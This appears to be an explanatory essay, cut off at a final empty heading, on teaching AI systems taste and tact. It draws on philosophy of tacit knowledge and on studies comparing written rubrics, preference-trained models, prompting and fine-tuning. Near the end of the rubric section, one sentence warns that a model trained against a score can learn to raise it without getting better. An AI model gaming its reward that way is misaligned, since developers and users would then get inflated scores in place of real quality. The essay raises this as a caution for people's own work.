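# Teaching AI systems taste, tact and other qualities that are hard to put into words

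## Why taste and tact resist written rules

Teaching an AI system taste or tact means training it towards a quality that people can recognise but cannot fully define. Good prose is the usual example, but a considerate reply to someone in trouble and a proof that mathematicians find elegant are others. Programmers normally write down what a machine should do, but written descriptions of these qualities always seem to leave something out. Developers convey the rest largely by showing the system examples and recording which of its attempts people liked better.

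A condolence note can follow all the usual advice and still be tactless. Suppose a woman's father, Robert, has died. He walked out on the family when she was six, and everyone in her office knows it. A colleague looks up how to write a condolence note and follows the advice, which is to write promptly, keep it short, name the dead man, say something good about him, and offer help. The note says that the colleague was sorry to hear about Robert, that he was plainly a devoted father, and that she need only ask if she wants anything.

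Each rule for writing a condolence note is sensible, but it fails in some similar case. One rule might be not to praise the dead to somebody they hurt. But if a daughter made peace with her father in his last months, a note with nothing kind about him would seem to condemn him. Perhaps the writer should follow the way she talks about him herself. But at work she talks about him politely, for her own reasons, and an old friend who did the same would seem evasive. A short note that is right from a colleague would seem cold from a sister. A joke is out of the question except in a family where everyone was waiting for one, and even there it probably shouldn't come from an in-law. Yet people who know the family would mostly agree within seconds on which of two notes to send.

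In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) distinguish two kinds of action that help to explain why taste and tact resist written rules. Anyone who repeats the movement of a salute has saluted again, but a greeting has to change with the setting. The same gesture somewhere else may come across as a joke, or as hostile or mad. Condolences also have to change with the setting.

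Prose style is also hard to capture in written rules. The essay *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the "It's not X, it's Y" construction that readers now associate with AI writing. It is a good technique in moderation, direct and clarifying, but AI systems overuse it until it grates. Adding "in moderation" to the rule doesn't help much, because judging what counts as moderation is the skill the rule was supposed to teach.

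### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to the philosophy of science, called this sort of knowledge "tacit". It shows in what people do or choose, but they cannot fully state it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he began from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

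*Tacit Knowing*, an earlier paper by Polanyi (1962), describes the mechanism. A person attends to a whole, such as a face or a spoken sentence, by relying on many details without attending to them. If she turns her attention to the details, she tends to lose her grasp of the whole. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. People can list the details up to a point, and the list can help a learner, but the learner must still find the knack of putting them together. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features. Even with so thorough a rubric (a written list of criteria), the resulting picture served only as one clue among others.

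People's accounts of what they rely on can also be wrong. In experiments that Polanyi reports, subjects saw a series of nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. A developer who interviews good editors and turns their answers into instructions risks including similar errors.

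Still, people could put some of their unstated knowledge into words if they tried. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). An expert may be keeping it secret, or may not have realized that the novice needed to be told. Much of the skill that seems wordless could be of this kind. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry describes a study in which he and his colleagues filmed routine medical consultations, then interviewed the doctors and patients while showing them the recording. Most of the comments were about things the speakers had simply not noticed during the visit. Henry sorted the comments by Collins's scheme only after most of the study was finished, so the proportion is rough, but it is a reason to interview people carefully before concluding that something can't be put into words.

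Dependence on context is a harder obstacle, because the list of relevant circumstances has no end. The condolence note is one example. Kindness in doctors is another. One of Henry's patients was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one, and she could easily say so, but nobody can supply a formula for kindness that would work in every consulting room.

Other qualities depend on the practice of a group, which changes over time. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Although one of them called it professionally done, they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. Collins and Thorne recount that their reasons included an unknown journal, a suspicious pattern of citations, something about the style, and a feeling that the time for papers against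 relativity had passed. Someone could turn the complaint about citations into an index, but choosing the cut-off would be hard. The feeling that a topic's time has passed comes from conversations among specialists, much of which is never written down.

Collins classifies tacit knowledge a little differently. He puts bodily skills such as cycling, which matter less for text, in a separate class called somatic tacit knowledge, and he treats dependence on context and dependence on a group as a single kind, collective tacit knowledge. People can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but they cannot do this with collective knowledge, or at least not "as far as we can foresee", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers. In his example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but people who know what their neighbours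 will accept still have to judge how far a loaf can vary and remain acceptable.

Something can also pass from one person to another without either of them knowing it. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No scientist there succeeded from written sources alone. The inductance of one lead later turned out to matter, and early builders had got it right by copying designs with a short lead, without knowing why. The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that this was not knowledge of any kind, since nobody was sensitive to the length of the lead. That seems right, and it applies with some force to machines that learn by copying. They can pick up features of the examples that nobody had in mind, and while the short lead happened to be useful, other such features may not be.

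### Why examples do not settle the next case

Polanyi saw a difficulty even with showing examples, the obvious alternative when rules fail. When someone defines a word by pointing at instances, the learner still has to work out what the instances have in common.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has correctly continued the series 2, 4, 6, 8 up to 1,000. Asked to carry on, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", and endlessly many others.

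Saul Kripke sharpened the point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Define a second operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. If the person has always meant plus by "+", the answer is 125. If they meant "quus", which matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, the answer is 5. Their past answers fit both operations. Kripke argued that nothing in the person's head determines which one they meant either, because any instruction they gave themselves, such as "count both heaps together", can be reinterpreted in the same way. He found a solution in Wittgenstein based on community agreement. People credit someone with having grasped addition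 when that person's answers keep agreeing with theirs, and they agree because humans react to the same training in much the same way. Many philosophers reject this reading of Wittgenstein, who also wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. Whether or not Kripke read him correctly, a finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner needs something besides the examples to reach the expected next answer.

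In taste and tact, the wrong rules that fit a set of examples are ordinary ones. Twenty good condolence notes may all be warm, but they may also all be under eighty words and mention the weather at the funeral. A human apprentice ignores the weather without being told to.

Whether a machine does so depends on how much of the human reaction it has acquired. In the 1980s, computer scientists built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and coding their rules. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says these failed partly because following a rule often involves knowing when to break it. He thinks systems that learn from large amounts of human language come much closer to the way a person grows into a society. But in his view they lack the early family upbringing that gives people their moral bearings, and developers have to correct for that afterwards.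 So a language model starts with some share of the common reactions, and finding out how large a share takes testing rather than philosophy.

### Judgement without a code

John McDowell applied these ideas to character in his paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979). A kind person reliably sees what kindness calls for. McDowell denies that they must do this by applying a principle, even unknowingly, that a careful observer could write down. However subtle a written code is, he argues, applying it mechanically will in some cases strike the kind person as wrong, because the code failed to capture what they knew and not because they have had a change of heart.

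McDowell uses Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, without a principle, a kind person has only a string of reactions and nothing to be consistent about. If even following the instruction "add 2" does not rest on a formula that guarantees the next step, it is unfair to demand one for kindness and call the kind person irrational for lacking it.

Even if he is right that no code can capture virtue, people can still learn it from cases, as children plainly do. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made this point in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words like "right" from a limited number of instances, then apply them to new ones and largely agree. This would be a miracle if the instances had nothing in common that a learner could detect, so there is a pattern, even if nobody can say what it is.

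McDowell could accept a good part of this, since he thinks upbringing teaches virtue. But he would resist the idea that someone who did not share the concerns of kind people could pick out the pattern from its observable features alone. Whether a machine could do so is the central question, and it is partly empirical. A trained neural network is in one sense a very long code made of numbers, so "uncodifiable" has to mean that no person could write a code that another person could apply. A network doesn't need that sort of code. Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that models trained directly on human judgements predicted those judgements better than written criteria did, though they do not claim to show that tacit knowledge is the cause.

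### Taste and preference

So far "taste" has meant whatever the relevant people agree on. But people also say that most readers are wrong about a book, meaning that those readers have misjudged its quality.

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume looked for "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled". He granted that beauty depends on feeling but pointed out that nobody treats all feelings as equal. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, he argued, would seem as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He also used a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until they empty the barrel and find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom, which shows that both tasters were right.

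No physical evidence can settle whether a novel is good, so Hume relied on the joint verdict of good critics, people with practice, wide comparison and no prejudice. But we may need to know which works are good before we can tell who the good critics are. Pierre Bourdieu held that taste follows social class and that cultivating it is largely a way of joining the elite. Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things* (2026), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, finds this too jaded because it leaves out the private histories by which people come to love particular things. She prefers an idea that Hannah Arendt took from Kant, that someone making a judgement of taste, unlike someone who just says "I like it", is trying to win others round, even though the judgement cannot compel agreement as a proof does.

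Someone has to decide whose reactions an AI system should learn taste from, since the choice of training method leaves that open. Chayka's *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"* describes a New York Times poll in which readers chose between passages from well-known literature and passages written by AI. Nearly half preferred the AI passages. Those passages may have been that good, or, as Chayka suggests, life online may have warped people's ability to exercise taste. Either way, a system trained on those votes would treat the two kinds of passage as about equal. A panel of critics would probably give a different result, but their choices might reflect the manners of their class as well as their judgement.

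### How training works, and what a developer can supply

Nguyen describes how she learned design in machine learning terms. As a teenager she scrolled through thousands of posters, magazines and websites. She later took classes and held jobs, with regular feedback from colleagues and mentors. These stages roughly parallel those of building a language model, though she doubts that scale alone can replace a person's selectivity.

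A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict each next word or fragment of a word in a vast quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the words or fragments that came next more probable. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a cruel letter or a bad poem, and has no particular tendency to write kindly or well.

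*Fine-tuning* means training this model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. If the developer trains it to predict a few thousand replies that thoughtful people wrote, the model shifts towards writing similar replies.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model, called the *policy*, on its own attempts. The policy writes several answers to a request, each answer receives a score, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, a program can score answers by checking whether they are correct. No program can check tact this way, and training produces too many answers for people to read. So developers commonly train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers in people's place. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give the marked answers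 higher scores, and it then scores the policy's new answers.

Nobody in that procedure has to say why one answer is better, which makes it attractive for teaching qualities that are hard to put into words. But the difficulty with examples remains. The comparisons are finite, the reward model has learned one of the many rules that fit them, and the policy will soon write things unlike anything in the pairs.

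Spangher and colleagues match three training regimes to how far people can spell out the target. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on programs that check the output. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the answers, usually by written principles. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's own judgements, as above. These regimes, together with fine-tuning, draw on a handful of signals:

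| Signal | What people supply | What they have to put into words |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An example of the wanted output, or an edited version of a poor one | Nothing about why it is good |
| Preference pair | Two outputs for the same request, with a record of which is better | Nothing, though some raters add a reason |
| Existing judgement | Votes, prizes, acceptances and rejections that people made for purposes of their own | Nothing |
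| Critique | Comments on a particular output | What is wrong with this one |
| Written criteria | A rubric, or a behaviour specification (a developer's document on how its models should behave) | The standard, for every case |
| Automatic check | A program that tests the output, for instance by running the code | The standard, exactly enough for a computer |

Written criteria miss much of what makes up taste and tact, but people can read a rubric and dispute it before training starts. Nobody can do that with a hundred thousand preference pairs, and a developer who wants to know what rule the reward model learned from them has to run experiments on the model.

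## Measuring how much of the target can be written down

Before collecting training data, a developer has to decide how far to rely on written criteria. These are the better choice wherever they capture most of what people care about, because they can be inspected. To measure whether they do, a developer can take texts that people have already judged, predict those judgements from the criteria alone, and then see how much better a model predicts them after training on the judgements directly.

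Spangher and colleagues ran this comparison in October 2026 in seven domains: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. They divide it into 42 tasks, such as predicting which short stories Reddit users voted up or which papers a conference accepted. Most of the judgements come from crowds, some from gatekeepers who accept or reject each submission, and some from experts who pick a few winners. None were made for the study. Only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, and the rest are totals of votes, likes, citations and so on.

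### Three predictors

Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors of people's judgements, with all three available for 28 tasks. The first uses only programs, which can check whether new code passes its tests or how a writer divides a story into paragraphs. The second adds criteria written in words, and an AI judge (a language model instructed to score texts) scores each text on every criterion. For fiction, the criteria include whether the prose reads smoothly aloud and whether small tensions make the reader want to continue. For the third, they fine-tuned a language model on the texts and judgements without telling it what to look for. They also trained a version that saw the criterion scores, and they report whichever did better.

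They score each predictor by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred item above a randomly chosen non-preferred one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The *verifiability gap* is how much the AUC rises when written criteria are added to the programs. The *articulability gap* is how much further it rises with direct training.

The articulability gap means little if the criteria are poor, so the team put much of its work into finding good ones. It drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. It also searched for criteria automatically, for instance by showing a language model texts with their outcomes and asking what might explain the difference. The team then rewrote the judge's instructions for each criterion until further changes stopped helping.

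The gap also means little if the directly trained model relies on cues unrelated to quality. To find such cues, the team scrambled the words of each text. A criterion that still predicts the outcome on scrambled text is measuring length or vocabulary, even if its name describes something else. The team also checked whether each criterion still predicted the outcome among items that shared a suspected cue, such as stories of similar length. To check these tests, they planted a cue by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the upvoted jokes and 15% of the others. The tests detected this cue even when the team disguised it as a criterion about comic craft.

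Some good criteria may have escaped the search altogether. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how often new ones still turn up, and Spangher and colleagues treat criteria in the same way. If *G* is the AUC that the search has gained so far, and *μ* is the share of proposals in the last round that were new, they estimate that the undiscovered criteria are worth at most:

*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

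For story votes, *G* was 0.015 and *μ* was 0.367, which gives a limit of about 0.009. The formula assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, and it isn't very reliable. The team tested it by cutting searches short and comparing the limit with what the later rounds gained. They report in the main text that the limit held in all 30 tests, but the full table in the appendix shows that it held in 18. Most of the failures came early in a search. More worryingly, when they added criteria from three other published search methods, the AUC for stories rose by 0.038, about four times the supposed limit.

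### A worked example

The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts posts story ideas, and users write stories in response and vote on them. Programs alone predicted the votes with an AUC of 0.609. Written criteria raised this to 0.665, and direct training raised it to 0.792. Since guessing already gives 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture is:

articulated share = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

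(A footnote in the paper prints this formula with the directly trained model's AUC on both the top and the bottom, which would make every share 100%. The percentages in the paper follow the version above.)

The 57% is probably too low. Adding the criteria from the other search methods and an allowance for undiscovered ones raises the written criteria to 0.712 and the share to about 73%. Timing is a further problem, because a story's posting time and position in the thread alone predict votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than any of the models did by reading the stories. The gap was 0.097 after the team controlled for 70 other suspect cues, and 0.037 after they also controlled for timing. When they compared only stories with similar places in the posting order, the gap was between 0.057 and 0.089. So a gap remains, but a good part of the original 0.127 has other explanations.

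Better judges don't seem to close the gap. Across five AI judges, the AUC of the written criteria on this task ranged from 0.619 with the weakest judge to 0.660 with the strongest. Rewriting a selection of the criteria to suit each judge added at most about 0.01. All five judges were open models of modest size, so a frontier model might score higher with the same criteria.

A further experiment helps show what the criteria miss. The AI judge wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how people had voted. A model trained only on these descriptions reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories. In a smaller run, reducing the descriptions to flat plot summaries made almost no difference. So a short description of a story keeps most of what readers liked about it. But nobody has managed to write down the general standard that connects such descriptions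 to the votes. McDowell thought that much the same kind of code could not be written for kindness.

### Which judgements resist being written down

The table gives one task from each domain. The shares follow from the formula above, using the criteria from the team's own search.

| What the predictors had to guess | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Direct training | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
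| Which stories readers upvoted | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Which papers other researchers cited most | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Which jokes readers upvoted | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which public comments got a response from a government agency | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Which answer a programmer accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Which answer to a mathematics question the asker accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
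| Which articles editors put on the homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Fiction and academic research have the largest gaps, but even mathematics and software have some. The written criteria missed up to 26% of the predictable preference in mathematics and up to 28% in software, depending on the task. Programs that check formulas and proofs scored no better than 0.55 at predicting which mathematics answer people accepted, presumably because people also want clear, brief answers.

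Humour was not among the hardest fields to put into words, although Spangher and colleagues had expected it to be. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes, but programs could check only about a third of what the criteria captured. The strongest criteria included whether a joke misdirects the reader before a reveal and how likely people are to share it.

The criterion about sharing is somewhat suspect because it comes close to asking the judge whether people will like the joke, and leaves the judge to work that out from what it absorbed in pretraining. So in this study, "articulable" means that the words are enough for an AI judge that already has a good deal of taste. A judge can also contribute a lot of its own knowledge, as it did with citations. When the team asked it to predict the outcome without any criteria, it scored 0.835, well above the 0.724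 achieved with the criteria, though it may have remembered some of the papers.

The written criteria captured judgements of whole works, such as stories and papers, less well than judgements of answers to a question. On average they missed 30% of the predictable preference for whole works and 13% for answers. The team noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. Jokes don't fit it, perhaps because they are so short.

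The median gap also varied with who made the judgement. It was 0.022 for experts' selections, 0.044 for gatekeepers' decisions and 0.047 for crowd votes. The team suggests that experts who have to defend their choices favour reasons they can state. That is plausible, but experts' selections were also the hardest to predict by any method, which left less room for a gap. For example, on one list of the year's best very short fiction, the written criteria did at least as well as direct training but reached only 0.605.

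The gap also tended to be larger when more people's judgements went into the outcome (a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks), as Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would predict. But votes involve more people than experts' selections do, so the correlation largely repeats the difference between the two, and most of the variation between tasks remains unexplained.

Some apparent gaps come from mixing groups that disagree. In one test, the predictors had to guess which posts the moderators of four Reddit communities had removed. The written criteria scored 0.606 with all four communities together, and between 0.696 and 0.837 when the same criteria were fitted to each community separately. Each community's standards were fairly easy to state, but the communities weighted the criteria differently. Eight tasks in other fields showed no such improvement, so separating groups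 won't help every rubric, but it is easy to check.

### What a gap costs

A developer usually wants to know how often a rubric will pick the wrong output, which a difference in AUC doesn't measure. Spangher and colleagues therefore measured *selection regret*. They took groups of texts that had competed with each other, such as stories written for the same prompt, and identified the text each predictor ranked highest. Selection regret is how much more often people had chosen the directly trained model's top text than the rubric's.

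For 523 story prompts, the directly trained model picked a story that readers had favoured 72.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the written criteria and 54.2% for random choice. The regret, which is the gap between the model and the criteria, is therefore about 6 percentage points. Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, although several had only a few groups to compare. The one negative result came from a cartoon caption contest in which neither predictor was given the cartoon.

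A small gap doesn't guarantee small regret. On the mathematics site, the criteria left a smaller gap when predicting which answer the asker would accept than when predicting votes, yet regret was higher for accepted answers (6.7 points against 4.1). When the candidates are close, a slightly worse predictor makes many more mistakes.

The team also looked at text written by AI systems, which is what a developer would be scoring in training. For each story prompt, they collected human stories and stories from several language models, then ranked them with both predictors. The directly trained model's top-ranked story was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked story was at only about the 60th percentile in the trained model's ranking. Choosing by written criteria therefore seems to lose more of the unstated preference than choosing by the trained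 model loses of the stated one.

For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff, while the trained model favoured a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Over thousands of generated stories, the criteria rewarded escalation and payoff, but the trained model put more weight on rhythm, subtext and voice.

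This evidence is suggestive but thin. The asymmetry shrank to about 5 percentile points for stories and jokes once the team excluded stories from a model related to the trained predictor, and it disappeared for mathematics answers. No people judged the generated texts, so nobody knows which favourites were better. The written criteria also picked a human story more often than the trained model did (74% of the time against 55%, in the larger set of prompts), which counts against treating the trained model as the standard of good taste. The team did no reinforcement learning, so they have not shown that training a model against written criteria would make it lose the unstated part.

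### Would better rubrics close the gap?

No editor, comedian or mathematician wrote a rubric for the study, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that an expert in a field might capture what their criteria missed. They also stress that ruling out other explanations does not prove that what the criteria missed is tacit knowledge.

Other researchers are more optimistic about rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that learns criteria and their weights from preference pairs. It comes close to human-written rubrics on one benchmark, and the paper concludes that the weakness of current rubrics is largely due to how developers obtain them. But the system learned from the preferences of a single AI judge, so its criteria may still miss what human readers like.

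*Auto-Rubric* (2025) argues that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences, because each further criterion adds less. The story criteria levelled off too: increasing their number from 8 to 144 raised the AUC only from 0.607 to 0.665, and direct training still did much better. Diminishing returns show that a search is finding little that is new, which can happen well before the criteria capture everything people care about.

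One rubric may not suit every request. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested rubrics on pairs of long research reports. General criteria written by people were little better than chance at predicting which of the two reports readers preferred. Criteria that a model generated for each question did substantially better, particularly when the model had been trained on human preferences. A condolence note and a complaint to an airline probably need different rubrics too.

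### Why asking people is not enough

Asking people what they want may not replace the measurement, because psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately explain their judgements. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of those judgements. When people explain a choice, they often offer a plausible theory of what should have mattered, which may or may not match what did. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had influenced them when asked.

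*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from AI systems with what they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, factual accuracy and safety, and then talked with AI systems. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored the answers from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 scored answers.

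Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had never asked about it. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. Answers with lists and headings also tended to score higher, and refusals lower. The researchers used features of the text to measure qualities that people had called important, such as variety of vocabulary for creativity and the number of cautionary phrases for safety. On average across these measures, people who said they cared more about a quality did not detectably reward the matching feature more.

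These measures are crude, since an answer can be safe without any cautionary phrases. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a measure based on how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. On this measure, people who said they cared more about a quality did give relatively higher scores to models that others found strong in it. So people seem to know roughly which qualities they value, but their stated priorities don't reveal which features of a text will make them see those qualities in it. A rubric has to specify those features, unless its judge can recognise the qualities as people do.

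Concrete complaints were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in feedback on other conversations gave less weight to length in their scores, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. A developer writing a rubric would probably learn more from "this should have been half as long" than from a survey in which everybody says helpfulness matters. But the study covers short sessions with models from late 2023, and even the concrete feedback improved predictions of people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points.

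### Deciding when a rubric is enough

No study gives a threshold above which a rubric is safe to use, but the evidence supports a reasonable procedure.

1. Decide whose judgement counts and collect real choices by those people, ideally between several outputs for the same request. Record which group each person belongs to, in case the groups weigh things differently. Keep some of the choices aside for testing.

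2. Draft the criteria from people's reactions to particular outputs. Ask what they would change in this reply and why they preferred the other one. If the requests vary a lot, write separate criteria for each kind.

3. Have two people and an AI judge apply the criteria independently. Written rules can leave more room for disagreement than they seem to. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same code to identical conditions. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, and adding rules did not.

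4. Test the rubric on the choices kept aside, next to a model trained directly on the others. Include a third predictor that knows only superficial things such as length and time of posting. If it does as well as the trained model, the gap may have nothing to do with taste. Calculate selection regret as well as AUC, and don't read much into AUC gaps below about 0.02, which Spangher and colleagues consider too small to rely on.

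5. Check that there is enough data for the comparison to mean anything. The model that reached 0.802 on story votes had about 77,000 stories to learn from. With 6,000 stories, the same method averaged 0.714. A developer with a few hundred examples may find no gap simply because the trained model hasn't learned much yet.

6. Look for more criteria from a different source, such as an expert who had no part in the first draft. When these stop helping, collect the cases in which the rubric and the trained model disagree, and ask people to choose again without knowing which system picked which output. If they side with the rubric, the trained model has probably learned a misleading cue.

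If the rubric predicts people's choices well enough, the developer should use it. If it clearly falls short, it can still cover what people can state, while examples or comparisons supply the rest. Where even the trained model predicts people's choices badly, people should probably keep making those choices themselves. A rubric that passes on human writing needs another test on writing from the developer's own model before it guides training, because a model trained against a score can learn to raise it without getting better.

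## Teaching by examples and edits

When a rubric isn't enough, a developer can show the system examples of good work. The developer can include them in the request or use them for further training. Examples can come from users' corrections to the system's drafts, among other sources.

### Examples in the prompt

The easiest method is to put examples in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Someone who wants emails in her own style gives the model five of her old emails and a summary of what the new one should say. The model's weights don't change, but the most plausible continuation of five emails in one voice is a sixth in the same voice. Researchers call this in-context learning. Anyone with a few examples can do it, though the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

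*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts by 400 ordinary authors. Models received a summary of something the person had written, with or without five other texts by that person, and wrote their own version. Programs trained to recognise authors then checked the imitations. When GPT-4o imitated emails, the right author was among a program's top five guesses 60% of the time with examples and 29% without. Blogs were much harder to imitate, and a program that decides whether two texts share an author accepted only about a fifth of the imitated posts.

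Going from two examples to ten made little difference, so a prompt needs only a few. But adding more doesn't seem to convey what the first few missed, which in these tests was mostly the looser, more personal side of informal writing. No people judged the imitations. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer pairs each demonstration with a request that could have led to it, then trains the model to predict the demonstration from the request. Passages from books don't come with requests, so the developer has to make them up, usually by having a model describe each passage.

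In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used this method to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate these authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and details of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt.

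The team also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work to write each passage from its description. They left out the passages that the writers were imitating.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose either the better written passage or, when shown the author's original, the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay readers were 516 college graduates. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

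| Readers and question | AI with examples in the prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Lay readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, this gives:

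odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

The experts' 74% therefore corresponds to an odds ratio of about 8. The table's percentages for prompting were calculated by applying this formula in reverse. The experts had a fairly slight preference for the fine-tuned models on quality, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 63%.

Still, fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict. Much of the gain seems to come from removing the model's own habits, which examples in a prompt don't override. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés partly explained why experts disliked the flagged passages. Authors with more published text didn't get better imitations, but all of them had published whole books, so we can't tell from this how little text would be enough.

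The experiment varied the examples as well as the training method. The fine-tuned models learned from complete works, while the prompted models and the human writers received 20 excerpts. Every model was also told what should happen in the passage, so fine-tuning taught the models how an author says things, and the experiment didn't test whether they could choose what to say. Tact often depends mainly on that choice, such as whether to mention the dead man's virtues at all.

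*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes an experiment with the same pattern of results and adds interviews with the writers. After learning that they had preferred AI writing, many of them argued that the value of writing lies in its process and intention. They may have been rationalising, but a blind comparison does leave both out.

### Getting more from a few demonstrations

Most people haven't written a shelf of books. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed a method called DITTO for people who can supply fewer than ten demonstrations. It turns them into preference pairs:

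1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Have the model write several answers to each of the same requests.
3. Record each demonstration as better than each of these answers. Nobody compares them, because the method assumes that the person's own example is better than anything the model writes.
4. Train the model to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely.
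5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model, keeping the old answers.

In each batch of training data, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with one of the model's latest answers, and 20% compare a demonstration with an older answer. The other 10% treat a newer answer as better than an older one, on the assumption that the model is improving.

Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the demonstrations more likely. Training on the pairs also makes the model's usual output, such as "hope this message finds you well", less likely.

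In a study with 16 people, each participant wrote four emails as demonstrations and later compared emails that different methods had produced for new tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the demonstrations in its prompt, but 46.9% with instructions the participants had written and refined. The participants conveyed what they wanted better with examples than with instructions, even though many were PhD students used to prompting and GPT-4 was a much stronger model than the one DITTO trained.

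In separate tests on known authors, most of the benefit came from the first three demonstrations. One of the researchers also labelled 500 preference pairs, and training on them worked less well than training on four demonstrations. That is one person's data, but it suggests that writing a few good examples can save people from labelling many pairs.

Models trained with DITTO also lost some general skills, and often answered programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." The team fixed this by switching off the added training for unrelated requests. A harder problem is that DITTO trains the model against its own answers, including some that may be as good as the demonstration.

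### Learning from corrections

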